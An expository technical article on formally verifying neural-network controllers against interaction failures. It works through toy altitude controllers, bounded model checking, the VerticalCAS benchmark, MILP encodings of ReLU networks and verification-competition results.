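# Formal verification of learned controllers against interaction failures

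## Learned controllers, formal verification and interaction failures

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually carried out by software, to determine whether a system meets a stated requirement. It developed around digital hardware. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes how Intel and IBM built their own verification tools for chip designs, and how Intel invested heavily after the Pentium bug, an arithmetic error in a processor already on sale.

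A learned controller is harder to verify than a chip. Its rule for choosing actions is learned from data or reward, and is usually a neural network. Such networks fly drones, steer cars and balance walking robots. Sometimes the network simply picks a bad action when a better one was available. In an interaction failure, every part does what its designers asked, but the whole system still does harm. Interaction failures are harder to blame on anyone, and the usual practice of checking parts one at a time is badly suited to finding them.

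### A controller and its loop

The system under control is the plant: an aircraft, a car, a robot arm, together with the physical laws that move it. Controller and plant running together, each reacting to the other's output, form a closed loop. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of such a loop as

next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the current state, F(x) is the plant's own motion, u(x) is the network's output, B describes how that output acts on the plant, ε is a bounded disturbance such as wind, and δ is the length of a step. The safety question is whether any run from a given set of starting states can enter a given set of unsafe states within the horizon (the number of steps under analysis). Their definition also requires every run to reach a goal region.

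The simplest useful example has no drift, no disturbance and a step of length one. Let x be an aircraft's deviation from its assigned altitude, and let x' be the deviation one step later. Then x' = x + u, and the controller must choose u to bring x to zero.

A neuron adds up its inputs with certain weights and passes the sum through a simple function. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Two such neurons are enough here:

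h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), u = −1.2·h₁ + 1.2·h₂

When x is positive only h₁ is active, and u = −1.2x. When x is negative only h₂ is active, and u is again −1.2x. So the network computes u = −1.2x everywhere, and the closed loop is x' = x − 1.2x = −0.2x. From a deviation of 1 the aircraft goes to −0.2, then 0.04, then −0.008. It overshoots slightly and settles. (Practical controllers are larger, though sometimes not by much. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, report successful proofs for emergency-braking and cruise-control systems whose networks have fifty to two hundred neurons.)

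A property is a requirement precise enough for a machine to check. An example is that x, starting anywhere between −1 and 1, stays between −2 and 2 forever. A counterexample is a concrete run of the model that violates the property. A safety property rules out certain states, so a finite run that ends in one of those states is a counterexample.

### Two good controllers, one bad system

Now install a second copy of the same network, perhaps as a backup, and let both act on the plant:

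x' = x + u₁ + u₂

With either network switched off, the update is still x' = −0.2x, and the deviation dies away. With both running, each network corrects the whole error, so together they subtract 2.4 times the deviation, giving x' = x − 1.2x − 1.2x = −1.4x. A deviation of 1 becomes −1.4, then 1.96, then −2.744, growing by 40% and changing sign at each step.

The weights contain no bug. If the total correction is k times the deviation x, the loop is x' = (1 − k)x, which settles exactly when k is between 0 and 2. One network contributes 1.2, so the loop settles, but two contribute 2.4 and the deviation grows. Stability depends on the sum of the contributions, which neither network's own requirement includes.

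To put this generally, let C₁ to Cₙ be the components, φᵢ the local requirement on Cᵢ, P the plant and Φ the requirement on the whole system. Write ⊨ for "satisfies" and ∥ for "running together with". An interaction failure is a case in which

Cᵢ ⊨ φᵢ for every i, and yet P ∥ C₁ ∥ … ∥ Cₙ ⊭ Φ

The cause is that φ₁ to φₙ and the plant's laws do not together imply Φ. If they did, and each φᵢ still held after assembly, Φ would hold too. In the pair, φ₁ amounts to "while u₂ is zero, x stays between −2 and 2". After assembly, u₂ is no longer zero, so φ₁ holds vacuously, and its certificate is still valid but no longer bounds x.

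Software engineers call a version of this the feature interaction problem. They have known about it since the early 1990s, when telephone networks began to offer call forwarding and call waiting, which handle a call to a busy line differently. Atlee (2013), in *Feature Interactions*, defines it almost as above: every feature satisfies its own property, but the composition fails to satisfy all of those properties at once. The definition here is slightly wider, because Φ may be a property that no single component was responsible for, such as two aircraft keeping their distance. *WIFI* (Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) quotes a looser definition from a 2013 textbook, which refers to emergent behaviour "that cannot be easily deduced" from the individual features. Under that definition, whether a behaviour counts depends on who is doing the deducing. The divergence of the pair is an interaction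 failure even though one line of arithmetic predicts it.

### Testing, bounded search and proof without a time limit

An engineer who has not done the arithmetic would naturally test the pair by picking a start, running the loop and checking whether x leaves the permitted range. From a start of 0.001, the deviation reaches about 0.84 after twenty steps, and an automatic check reports success. The same run crosses the limit of 2 on step 23, while a run that starts at exactly zero never crosses it. A failed test proves that the model can leave the permitted range, but a pass covers only one of infinitely many possible runs.

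Bounded model checking covers all runs up to a fixed horizon. In the form that Biere and three co-authors first proposed in 1999, a program writes "some run of at most k steps violates the property" as a logical formula and passes it to a solver, which either finds values that make the formula true or establishes that none exist. If there is no violation, the engineer raises k and tries again. For the pair, the solver finds no violation at k = 2, because no run can get farther than 1.96 in two steps. At k = 3 it returns the run 1, −1.4, 1.96, −2.744. The solver finds the starting value itself, so the engineer doesn't have to guess one that leads to a violation. But an engineer who stopped at k = 2 would know only that no violation occurs within two steps. On the hardware of the time, Biere and colleagues found that the method beat its main rival as long as k stayed below roughly 60 to 80,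 and they did not present it as a way to show the absence of errors in most realistic cases.

Checking up to a bounded horizon is sometimes enough to prove a property. In *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues start from the fact that every finite model has a completeness threshold, a length such that if no counterexample exists up to it, none exists at all. This result does not give a threshold for a plant whose position and speed are real numbers, because such a plant has infinitely many states.

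Exhaustive verification without a time horizon needs a different kind of argument, based on an invariant, which is a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. In the single-controller case, every x between −1 and 1 moves to a value between −0.2 and 0.2. That range lies inside the original one, so x stays between −1 and 1 however many steps the loop takes. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, base their definition of safety for all time on the same idea. They compute the set of states the loop may occupy at each step until the newest set fits inside the previous one, and check that no state reached along the way is unsafe. Because their plant moves continuously while the controller acts only at intervals, the check must include the states between one action and the next.

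Each network now has a proof that it is safe on its own with no time limit, but the two together still fail at step three.

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe model safe, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the model is safe. Many practical tools are sound but incomplete because they replace the exact set of reachable states with an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. The extra states can cause false alarms. For the single controller, a crude tool might record that x lies between −1 and 1 and that u lies between −1.2 and 1.2, then conclude, without accounting for u's dependence on x, that x + u could be as large as 2.2, when the true maximum is 0.2. Splitting the range of x in half removes the false alarm for that step. For x between 0 and 1, u lies between −1.2 and 0, so x + u lies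 between −1.2 and 1, and the negative half is the mirror image. Akinwande and colleagues describe branch-and-bound, a refined version of this splitting, as the way the leading tools for single networks recover completeness.

Completeness may be impossible for a closed loop. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. This means no algorithm can decide reachability correctly in every case. So when a tool fails to certify a controller, the controller may be unsafe or the tool may have been too coarse, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

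All of these methods, including testing in a simulator, establish facts about a model. The single controller is provably safe if the plant is x' = x + u. If the real actuator pushes 1.7 times as hard as commanded, the loop becomes x' = −1.04x, and a deviation of 1 grows past 2 on the eighteenth step. The proof is still valid, but its model doesn't match the aircraft. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a project on removing debris from orbit, where requirements for a robotic gripper looked satisfactory in simulation but ran into the limitations of the physical hardware. The property being verified can also be wrong, because people write it and a verifier can only check a system against what they wrote.

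### Where components meet

Interaction failures can occur only where one component's behaviour changes another's situation. Systems with learned controllers have five such places worth treating separately, because the available methods handle some much better than others.

The simplest interaction is between a single controller and its plant. The local requirement on the network concerns single decisions, for instance that small sensor errors never change the chosen action. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that a controller can pass such a check at every time step and still violate safety, because small errors compound over a long run and because the controller's own actions determine which states it meets next. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that has not yet hit an obstacle but is already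 going too fast for braking to prevent a crash, so the action that caused the crash came several steps earlier. Most of the mature tools check the network alone, which researchers call open-loop verification. A property of single outputs does not describe states in which a crash has become unavoidable.

Some controllers consist of several networks and switch among them. VerticalCAS, a research collision-avoidance controller for aircraft, has nine small networks, and the previous advice determines which one computes the next. Switching can cause failures even when each network is safe on its own. Suppose a plant has two state variables, a and b. The first network gives a' = 2b and b' = 0, and the second gives a' = 0 and b' = 2a, where primes mark the values at the next step. Either network alone brings both variables to zero within two steps. But if the two alternate, starting with the second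 network at a = 1, b = 0, the state becomes (0, 2) and then (4, 0), and it continues to grow fourfold every two steps. Verifying each network separately would not detect this growth, because it results from the order in which the networks are used.

Perception and control interact when one network estimates the state from camera or sonar data and another acts on that estimate. Such chains can be long. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) mentions 18 learned models in Baidu's driving system Apollo. It also describes an experiment on an image-captioning system, which is not a controller but is also a chain of models. The system described a teddy bear "sitting on top of a computer" when the picture contained no computer. When researchers corrected the object detector's output by hand, so that it was flawless for that picture, the caption got worse and included a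 person who did not exist. This suggests that improving a system's parts one at a time may not make the whole system safe. Formal proof is harder still, because it is difficult even to specify what a correct perception network would do.

Learned components also interact with ordinary software, and features in conventional cars already interfere with each other. Atlee describes a case on slippery roads in which traction control brakes slipping wheels and cruise control responds by raising engine power to hold the set speed. The driver feels a sudden acceleration, and the car becomes hard to control. The remedy was to advise drivers not to use cruise control on slippery roads. Another interaction on Atlee's list weakened the brakes after the anti-lock system had activated, which lengthened the stopping distance and accounts for 62 reported crashes and 12 injuries. Neither case involved a learned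 component, but the same interactions could occur if a neural network replaced one of the features, and that feature's behavior would no longer be documented.

Finally, some agents interact with other agents, such as drones in a shared airspace or robots in one warehouse. Marzari and colleagues consider checking a cooperative team agent by agent, where the worst performer determines the safety of the whole team, and ask when such a check is enough. It is not enough for the pair of altitude controllers, because neither performs worse than the other and both pass a check that covers only what each does on its own.

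Several of these interactions are easy to overlook because the components need not exchange any messages. The two altitude controllers share no data and could come from different manufacturers; they interact only through x. Atlee (2014), in *Feature Modularity*, lists conflicting changes to a shared context as one kind of feature interaction, and the plant is such a context. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window that affect one another through the air of the room, so that a full account of any one of them would involve aerodynamics and the layout of the house. They quote the requirements engineer Michael Jackson's remark that "the physical world has no compositionality." This is a fair warning against relying on neat diagrams, but it is too strong as a general claim. The altitude controllers compose by simple addition, and requiring each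 to correct at most 0.9 times the deviation, always in the right direction, would have prevented the failure, because any total up to 1.8 keeps the loop bounded. The local requirements were too weak. It is much harder to determine whether stronger ones can be found for a real system and proved for a real network.

### The two obstacles

In principle, interaction failures need no special method. The two altitude networks together form one network with four neurons and two outputs, which any closed-loop verifier could treat as a single controller, and it would find the divergence at once. Two obstacles prevent this at realistic sizes. The first is that networks have no readable parts to reason from. In the example, the number that causes the divergence, 1.2, is easy to see among the weights, but Tran and Xiang describe practical networks as large, nonlinear and often incomprehensible to humans,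 so a verifier has no named variables or subroutines about which to prove intermediate facts. The second is that joined systems have very many states. An n-bit digital counter has 2ⁿ states, though its number of parts is only proportional to n, and the joint states of a team of agents likewise multiply with every member. For loops with nonlinear physics, Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle. Each difficulty blocks the natural way around the other. Engineers normally handle a system too large to search by dividing it and proving something simple about each piece, but a trained network does not come with simple things to prove.

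## Writing the safety property and modelling the whole system

Both obstacles arise during a proof. Before the proof starts, someone has to specify the property to prove and the system it should hold for.

The engineer must specify the unsafe states, the starting states, the horizon, the plant's equations, how often the controller acts, and which choices the model leaves open to people or surroundings. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems used in a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, and its cruise-control problem specifies all of these in a few lines. A network controls a car following another car. If we read the distances as metres, the gap starts between 79 and 100 metres, and both cars travel at 30 to 32 metres per second. The lead car then brakes at about 2 m/s². The network sets a new acceleration every tenth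 of a second, and the horizon is five seconds. The gap must stay at or above 10 + 1.4·v throughout, where v is the speed of the following car.

Sasaki and colleagues introduce this property as a collision check, but it requires a gap of 52 metres at 30 metres per second, so a controller can fail it without coming close to a crash. The lead car in this model only ever brakes gently, so a proof of the property does not cover emergency stops, and the verifier's output does not indicate this limitation.

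### Parts without specifications

Engineers can at least write a property for the whole car. Kästner and colleagues argue that they usually can't write one for a learned component, and that this undermines the normal way of building large systems. They contrast this with tax software in which one module computes income, another computes deductions, and a third writes the return. For any input, each module's output is either right or wrong, so if every module is right, an engineer can deduce that the return is right. If the return is wrong, the engineer can find the faulty module by checking each module's output against its input.

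None of this works for a network that recognises objects. Engineers train such a network because they can't write down the rule it should follow. They have only a score, such as 95% of test images right, and scores don't combine the way correctness does. Two components that are each right 95% of the time may fail on the same inputs or on different ones, and training may have adapted one to the usual mistakes of the other. In the notation used earlier, the local requirements φ₁ to φₙ are missing, so we can't derive Φ, the requirement on the whole system, from them.

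The main example in this argument is the teddy bear captioning experiment in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016). The captioning system has three learned parts. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, each with a confidence score. A language model, which never receives the picture, turns those words into 500 likely sentences. A ranker, which receives both the picture and the sentences, picks one. The bear in the picture was wearing glasses, but after the correction a person appeared in the caption. Nushi and colleagues attribute this to the language model. It rates a bear in glasses as unlikely, which is sensible for captions in general, and so it puts the glasses on a person instead.

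One caption shows that a repair can make the output worse, but not that it usually does. When Nushi and colleagues had crowdworkers correct the detector's output for 1,000 images, the share of satisfactory captions rose from 57.8% to 68.0%. Correcting only the activities (the verbs) lowered the share to 57.1%, which may be noise. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, slightly better than correcting both. Repairing all three parts of the system raised it to 86.9%. Better parts therefore normally improve captions on average, but a safety property has to hold on every run, including any where a repair makes the output worse.

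Kästner and colleagues answer their own argument by noting that ordinary software has weak specifications too, yet engineers still build working systems. Most of these specifications, when they are written at all, are prose documents that leave out side effects or resource use. In *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications*, Khoshmanesh, Yavuz and Lutz (2021) similarly observe that in highly configurable programs, the rules about which features may run together often exist only in the code. One of their examples is BusyBox, a collection of Unix utilities with over 1,000 options. Its command for listing files leaks memory when sorting and recursive listing are both on, because sorting moves the entry that the clean-up code treats as the start of the list.

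Engineers guard against interaction failures by testing the assembled system, isolating components from one another, and building in default rules for conflicts. For example, if several functions in a car suggest different target speeds, the software can take the lowest. A similar rule would have stabilised the loop with two altitude controllers. If the plant applies only the smaller of their corrections, the loop is x' = −0.2x again and the deviation shrinks towards zero.

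This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machine learning has broken software engineering. It is less help to a verifier, because coping means that things mostly work out, and a proof needs a definite statement.

### What "no collision" leaves out

A property of the whole system avoids much of the difficulty. "The aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other" is a statement about positions, so nobody has to decide what any network should output in a given state. The verifier treats the network as a fixed mathematical function and works out which states it can drive the plant into. A proof about the complete closed loop therefore doesn't need the missing φᵢ.

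An engineer still needs specifications for individual components to divide the proof among them, which requires contracts, or to decide which one to repair, because a counterexample is a run of the whole system and doesn't show which component is at fault. Modelling the system is also difficult when a camera supplies the state. The model then needs equations for the image that each position would produce in every kind of light and weather, and nobody has exact ones.

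Designers also want a controller to complete its task, not only to avoid crashes. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, trained a network to cross a frozen lake, modelled as a 3×3 grid with two holes. At each move, the agent may slide in the direction it chose or to either side. They proved that the agent stays out of the holes for up to ten moves, but an agent that avoided the holes and never reached the goal would also satisfy this property. They also found that their agent cannot guarantee reaching the goal in a given number of moves. Perhaps no controller could, since the agent may slide the wrong way every time.

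The optimisation used to design VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, penalised near misses, unnecessary alerts and reversals of earlier advice. The property "no collision" covers only the first of these, so a controller could satisfy it while repeatedly ordering pilots into unnecessary climbs.

### VerticalCAS in full

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, based VerticalCAS loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship. The other is the intruder, which flies level. Four variables describe an encounter:

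- h, the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's, from −3,000 to 3,000 feet
- v, the ownship's climb rate, from −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute (the papers write ḣ₀)
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation, from 0 to 40 seconds
- adv, the previous advisory

The system has nine possible advisories and nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network takes h, v and τ as inputs, has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and outputs nine scores, one for each possible advisory. The advisory with the highest score goes to the pilot and determines which network is used in the next second. Choosing the network based on the previous advisory helps the system avoid alternating between telling the pilot to climb and to descend.

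Unlike an object detector, these networks have a reference for their outputs. Julian and Kochenderfer computed a table of scores with a standard optimisation method, then trained the networks to reproduce it. The match is only approximate. On a simpler problem in the same paper, which they handled the same way, the network chose the table's action 97.8% of the time. The table is also only as good as the reward and pilot model used to compute it, so even a network that reproduced it perfectly would need checking in the loop.

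If v is in feet per second and the pilot's acceleration a is in feet per second squared, one step of one second is

h' = h − v − a/2

v' = v + a

τ' = τ − 1

adv' = the new advisory

The minus signs in the first line are correct, because h is the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship and so falls when the ownship climbs. The pilot chooses a. Sasaki and colleagues allow the following values, where g is 32.2 ft/s²:

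| Advisory | Instruction | Permitted accelerations |
|---|---|---|
| COC | Clear of conflict | −g/8, 0, g/8 |
| DNC | Do not climb | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 |
| DND | Do not descend | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 |
| DES1500 | Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 |
| CL1500 | Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 |
| SDES1500, SDES2500 | Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min | −g/3 |
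| SCL1500, SCL2500 | Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min | g/3 |

In Julian and Kochenderfer's model, a pilot who already complies with the advisory holds the current climb rate (a = 0). In Sasaki and colleagues' model, the pilot does so only if the advisory is also the same as the previous one. So when a descending pilot receives a new "do not climb" advisory, the pilot keeps the same descent rate in the first model but must descend faster in the second.

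The property differs as well. Julian and Kochenderfer start from every altitude and climb rate at τ = 40, with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory. They require the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically when τ reaches zero, which is when horizontal separation ends. (The check stops there, although real aircraft need a moment to pass each other.) In the competition version the intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, with τ = 25, and the ownship is descending towards it at one of four rates between 19.5 and 28.5 feet per second. The requirement is

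h(k) > 100 or h(k) < −100, for k = 1, …, 10 and every permitted choice by the pilot.

After ten seconds τ is still 15, so the aircraft in this benchmark never lose horizontal separation, and a violation is not a near mid-air collision. Sasaki and colleagues nevertheless describe the altitude band as the collision zone. Akintunde and colleagues more carefully call it potentially dangerous when τ is small. The designers' reward penalises vertical closeness only at τ = 0, so the benchmark tests the networks for something nobody trained them to do. It is therefore a reasonable exercise for verification tools but rather poor evidence about the quality of VerticalCAS.

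### Checking the units and signs

Akintunde and colleagues give one run that anyone can check by hand. The ownship starts with v = −22.5, the networks advise CL1500 for three seconds in a row, and the pilot responds each time with g/4, which is 8.05 ft/s². From h = −129 the equations give:

| Second | h (ft) | v (ft/s) | τ (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −129 | −22.5 | 25 |
| 1 | −110.525 | −14.45 | 24 |
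| 2 | −100.1 | −6.4 | 23 |
| 3 | −97.725 | 1.65 | 22 |

The last line is exactly the reported unsafe state, so the signs are right and the starting climb rate must be in feet per second. At −22.5 feet per minute, the ownship would barely be descending, and the same accelerations would immediately carry it away from the intruder. If the pilot keeps the same acceleration for a fourth second, h becomes −103.4 and the violation ends.

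Two published descriptions of the benchmark contain errors. Akintunde and colleagues and Sasaki and colleagues both give the advisories in feet per second, but a descent at 1,500 feet per second would be faster than sound. Sasaki and colleagues also print the update for τ with a plus sign, although they describe τ as falling by one each second. Julian and Kochenderfer's paper uses feet per minute and a minus sign. *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, part of the documentation for the competing tool JuliaReach, includes code that does the same, multiplying the climb rate by 60 before checking whether the pilot complies. Plots from CORA, another competitor, also show τ decreasing. The tools therefore seem to have run the intended equations, at least on these points.

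Code that followed the printed version would model a different aircraft. In the run above, the pilot accelerates at g/4 for six seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), then stops accelerating. With a threshold of 1,500 feet per second, the pilot would never stop accelerating. After ten seconds the ownship would be climbing at 58 feet per second, or 3,480 feet per minute, well beyond the range of the original model. It would also pull away from the intruder below faster than it should, so the mistake would make the system look safer than it is. With the wrong sign for τ, the networks would receive a countdown of 35 seconds after ten steps instead of 15.

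### How many pilots?

The pilot's response is unknown, so the property has to hold for every acceleration the model permits, and the model assigns them no probabilities. With at most three accelerations a step, ten steps allow at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences from each starting state. The true number is often smaller, because only one acceleration is permitted under a strengthened advisory or when the pilot is complying. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, and over the 40 seconds of the original problem it reaches 3⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

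Limiting the pilot to three accelerations is already a simplification. Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot choose any acceleration between g/4 and g/3. In *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, Botoeva proposed VerticalCAS as a benchmark and replaced such intervals with discrete values. Akintunde and colleagues do the same because their method needs every state to have a finite number of successors. The model therefore excludes a pilot who accelerates at 0.27g. This hardly matters while the advisories stay the same, since h depends linearly on the accelerations and its extremes occur at the extreme choices. But an intermediate acceleration can take the aircraft to a state where the network gives different advice, and the three-value model may contain no corresponding run.

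For tools that can't follow several choices at once, Sasaki and colleagues allow only one acceleration at each step, either the middle one or the "worst" one, which brings the ownship closer to the intruder. For a starting climb rate of −22.5, CORA proves the property with the middle acceleration but finds a violation with the "worst" one. The arithmetic above explains the difference, since a pilot who pulls 7g/24 under the same three advisories gets no closer than 102.8 feet. The "worst" pilot isn't necessarily the worst one over ten seconds, because moving closer now may trigger a stronger advisory later, so a proof for that pilot alone doesn't cover the other sequences of accelerations.

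### What a narrow model hides

A model can have correct units and still leave out what makes the components interact, and timing is easy to get wrong. Most digital controllers read the state at intervals and hold their output in between. One of the four tools in the 2026 competition, immrax, cannot represent this and treats every network as if it acted continuously. This would completely hide the two altitude controllers' failure. With a step of length one, each step multiplies the deviation x by −1.4, so it grows. If both networks act continuously, x changes at a rate of −2.4x and decays smoothly. A verifier would correctly prove the continuous model safe, even though the real controllers, which sample the state at intervals, are unsafe together.

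Julian and Kochenderfer document a failure of this kind in VerticalCAS. Their proof that no near mid-air collision occurs assumes that the pilot obeys each advisory immediately. When they allowed a delay of up to three seconds, by letting the pilot follow any advisory from that period, the guarantee no longer held.

In the reported failure, the ownship is slightly below the intruder, so VerticalCAS advises a descent. The pilot, still acting on older advice, climbs for three seconds and ends up above the intruder. Climbing is now the better way to avoid the intruder, so VerticalCAS reverses its advice, but by then the pilot has begun to descend. The cycle repeats until the aircraft meet. Each advisory is reasonable for the state in which the network issues it, and the pilot follows the advice, but late. This is an interaction failure between the network and the pilot, and the original model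 could not capture it because its pilot responded without delay.

The remedy was a rule that prevents the system from reversing its advice more than once. With that rule in the model, the proof succeeds again for delays of up to three seconds.

An interaction failure could also involve the intruder, which flies level in every version of the model described here. If the intruder carried its own copy of VerticalCAS and reacted too, both aircraft might climb or both might descend, much as the two altitude controllers both corrected the same error. The model can't show whether this would happen, because only one of its aircraft manoeuvres.

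If the model lets the pilot do anything at all, no controller can pass, because the pilot could fly into the intruder whatever the advice. Allowing even modestly more pilot behaviour can make safety harder to prove. When Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot accelerate at up to g/2, they lost the guarantee because their over-approximation of the reachable states overlapped the collision zone. The overlap may be a false alarm, since an over-approximation can include states that the aircraft can't actually reach.

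Treating the surroundings as random noise takes less work, but it can miss failures. Julian and Kochenderfer also studied a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. They disturbed its engine command, which is −1, 0 or 1, by up to w. In simulations with random disturbances, w did not affect how long the car took to reach the goal, because the disturbances cancelled out. When the disturbance always opposed the car, it still reached the goal in simulation for w below 0.5. Julian and Kochenderfer could prove this only up to w = 0.25, and they attribute part of the gap to over-approximation.

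A limit such as 0.25 is more useful than just "safe" because engineers can compare it with measurements from the real system. For VerticalCAS, they would need records of how hard pilots pull and how long they take to respond. Julian and Kochenderfer call an immediate response an unreasonable assumption, so the result for delays of up to three seconds is the one to compare with those records. That result applies only to a system that includes the rule against repeated reversals.

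## Exact search over one decision and over a fixed number of steps

Given a property and a model, a solver can search for a violation. The smallest useful search covers one decision by one network and checks whether any input in a given range can lead to a forbidden output. For ReLU networks, a solver can determine this exactly, without over-approximation. The same technique extends to a fixed number of steps of the closed loop.

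### Encoding a neuron

The solver needs the network as a set of linear equations and inequalities. Most of a ReLU network is already in this form, because weighted sums are linear. The exception is the neuron function y = max(0, z), which has two linear cases: either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0.

A solver can try the two cases in turn. Alternatively, as Akintunde and colleagues do, the engineer can add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

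y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, so y = z, and z can't be negative because y can't. When δ = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and z can't be positive. Linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and commercial MILP solvers are fast and mature.

The single altitude controller shows how such a solver works. Its deviation x starts between −1 and 1, and its two neurons are h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). Suppose we ask whether the next deviation, x' = x − 1.2h₁ + 1.2h₂, can reach 0.5. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule and lets each δ take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The largest x' this program allows is 0.6, at x = 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5. No real run does this, since h₂ is 0 when x is 0, so the solver splits the problem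 on δ₂, the variable for h₂:

- If δ₂ = 1, then x ≤ 0 and h₂ = −x. This gives x' = −0.2x − 1.2h₁, which is at most 0.2.
- If δ₂ = 0, then x ≥ 0 and h₂ = 0. Since h₁ is at least x, x' is at most zero.

Neither case reaches 0.5, so the solver has proved the property with three linear programs, and it never had to split on δ₁.

In the worst case every split doubles the work, and n neurons give 2ⁿ combinations. In practice, the amount of work depends on the bounds l and u. If l is positive or u is negative, only one case is possible and the neuron needs no δ. Tighter bounds also shrink the gap between the relaxed program and the real network, so the solver can discard more branches early. Exact tools therefore put much of their effort into computing tight bounds before they branch.

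### Why one decision can be hard

A VerticalCAS network has 100 ReLUs, so there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) combinations of cases. Probably no algorithm avoids this kind of growth on every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the one-decision problem is NP-complete (recounted in Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024, *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*). Sälzer and Lange later repaired parts of the proof, mainly the way it represented real numbers.

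A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The one-decision problem is in NP because, once the value of every δ is given, checking the solution only requires solving a linear program.

To show that it is as hard as the rest of NP, one can turn a known hard problem into a network. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Edoardo Manino built test networks from such problems for VNN-COMP, a yearly contest between tools that verify single networks, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough for the clause above:

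1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

This equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. The network's first output is the sum of these values. When every variable is 0 or 1, the sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. A fractional input such as a = 0.5 could also produce that sum, so a second output adds up max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1) over all the variables. Each term is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can tell whether any input makes the first output equal the number of clauses and the second equal zero can therefore solve 3-SAT. One hidden layer is enough, with one neuron for each clause and two for each variable, which is also the size of Manino's networks.

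NP-completeness describes the worst case. Trained networks are not built to encode logic puzzles, and many of their neurons have only one possible case over the range being checked.

### What the tools can do with one network

VNN-COMP is the best public measure of what exact methods can do. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools in 2025. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, and NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. The leading tools now compute linear bounds on a graphics processor, branch where the bounds are too loose, and compute again, instead of giving the whole network to a MILP solver. α,β-CROWN still uses a MILP for some smaller networks. It won again in 2026, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP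 2026)*.

The networks in the 2025 contest ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. These figures are easy to misread, because the difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary and how far:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Range of inputs to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve (safety certificates for controllers) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space |
| ACAS Xu (turn advisories for aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft states |
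| MetaRoom (indoor camera) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera shifts of around 0.01 mm, or tiny rotations |
| VGGNet16 (image classification) | 138 million | about 150,000 | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of an image |

In the contest, an image classifier with millions of parameters is checked only on inputs close to a single picture. A controller has to be safe in every state it might reach, and the benchmark that tests this uses networks a thousand times smaller. Controllers are often small anyway, so this difference is less discouraging than it sounds. ACAS Xu, a relative of VerticalCAS, consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. When researchers first verified its ten properties, individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 contest allowed 116 seconds for each check.

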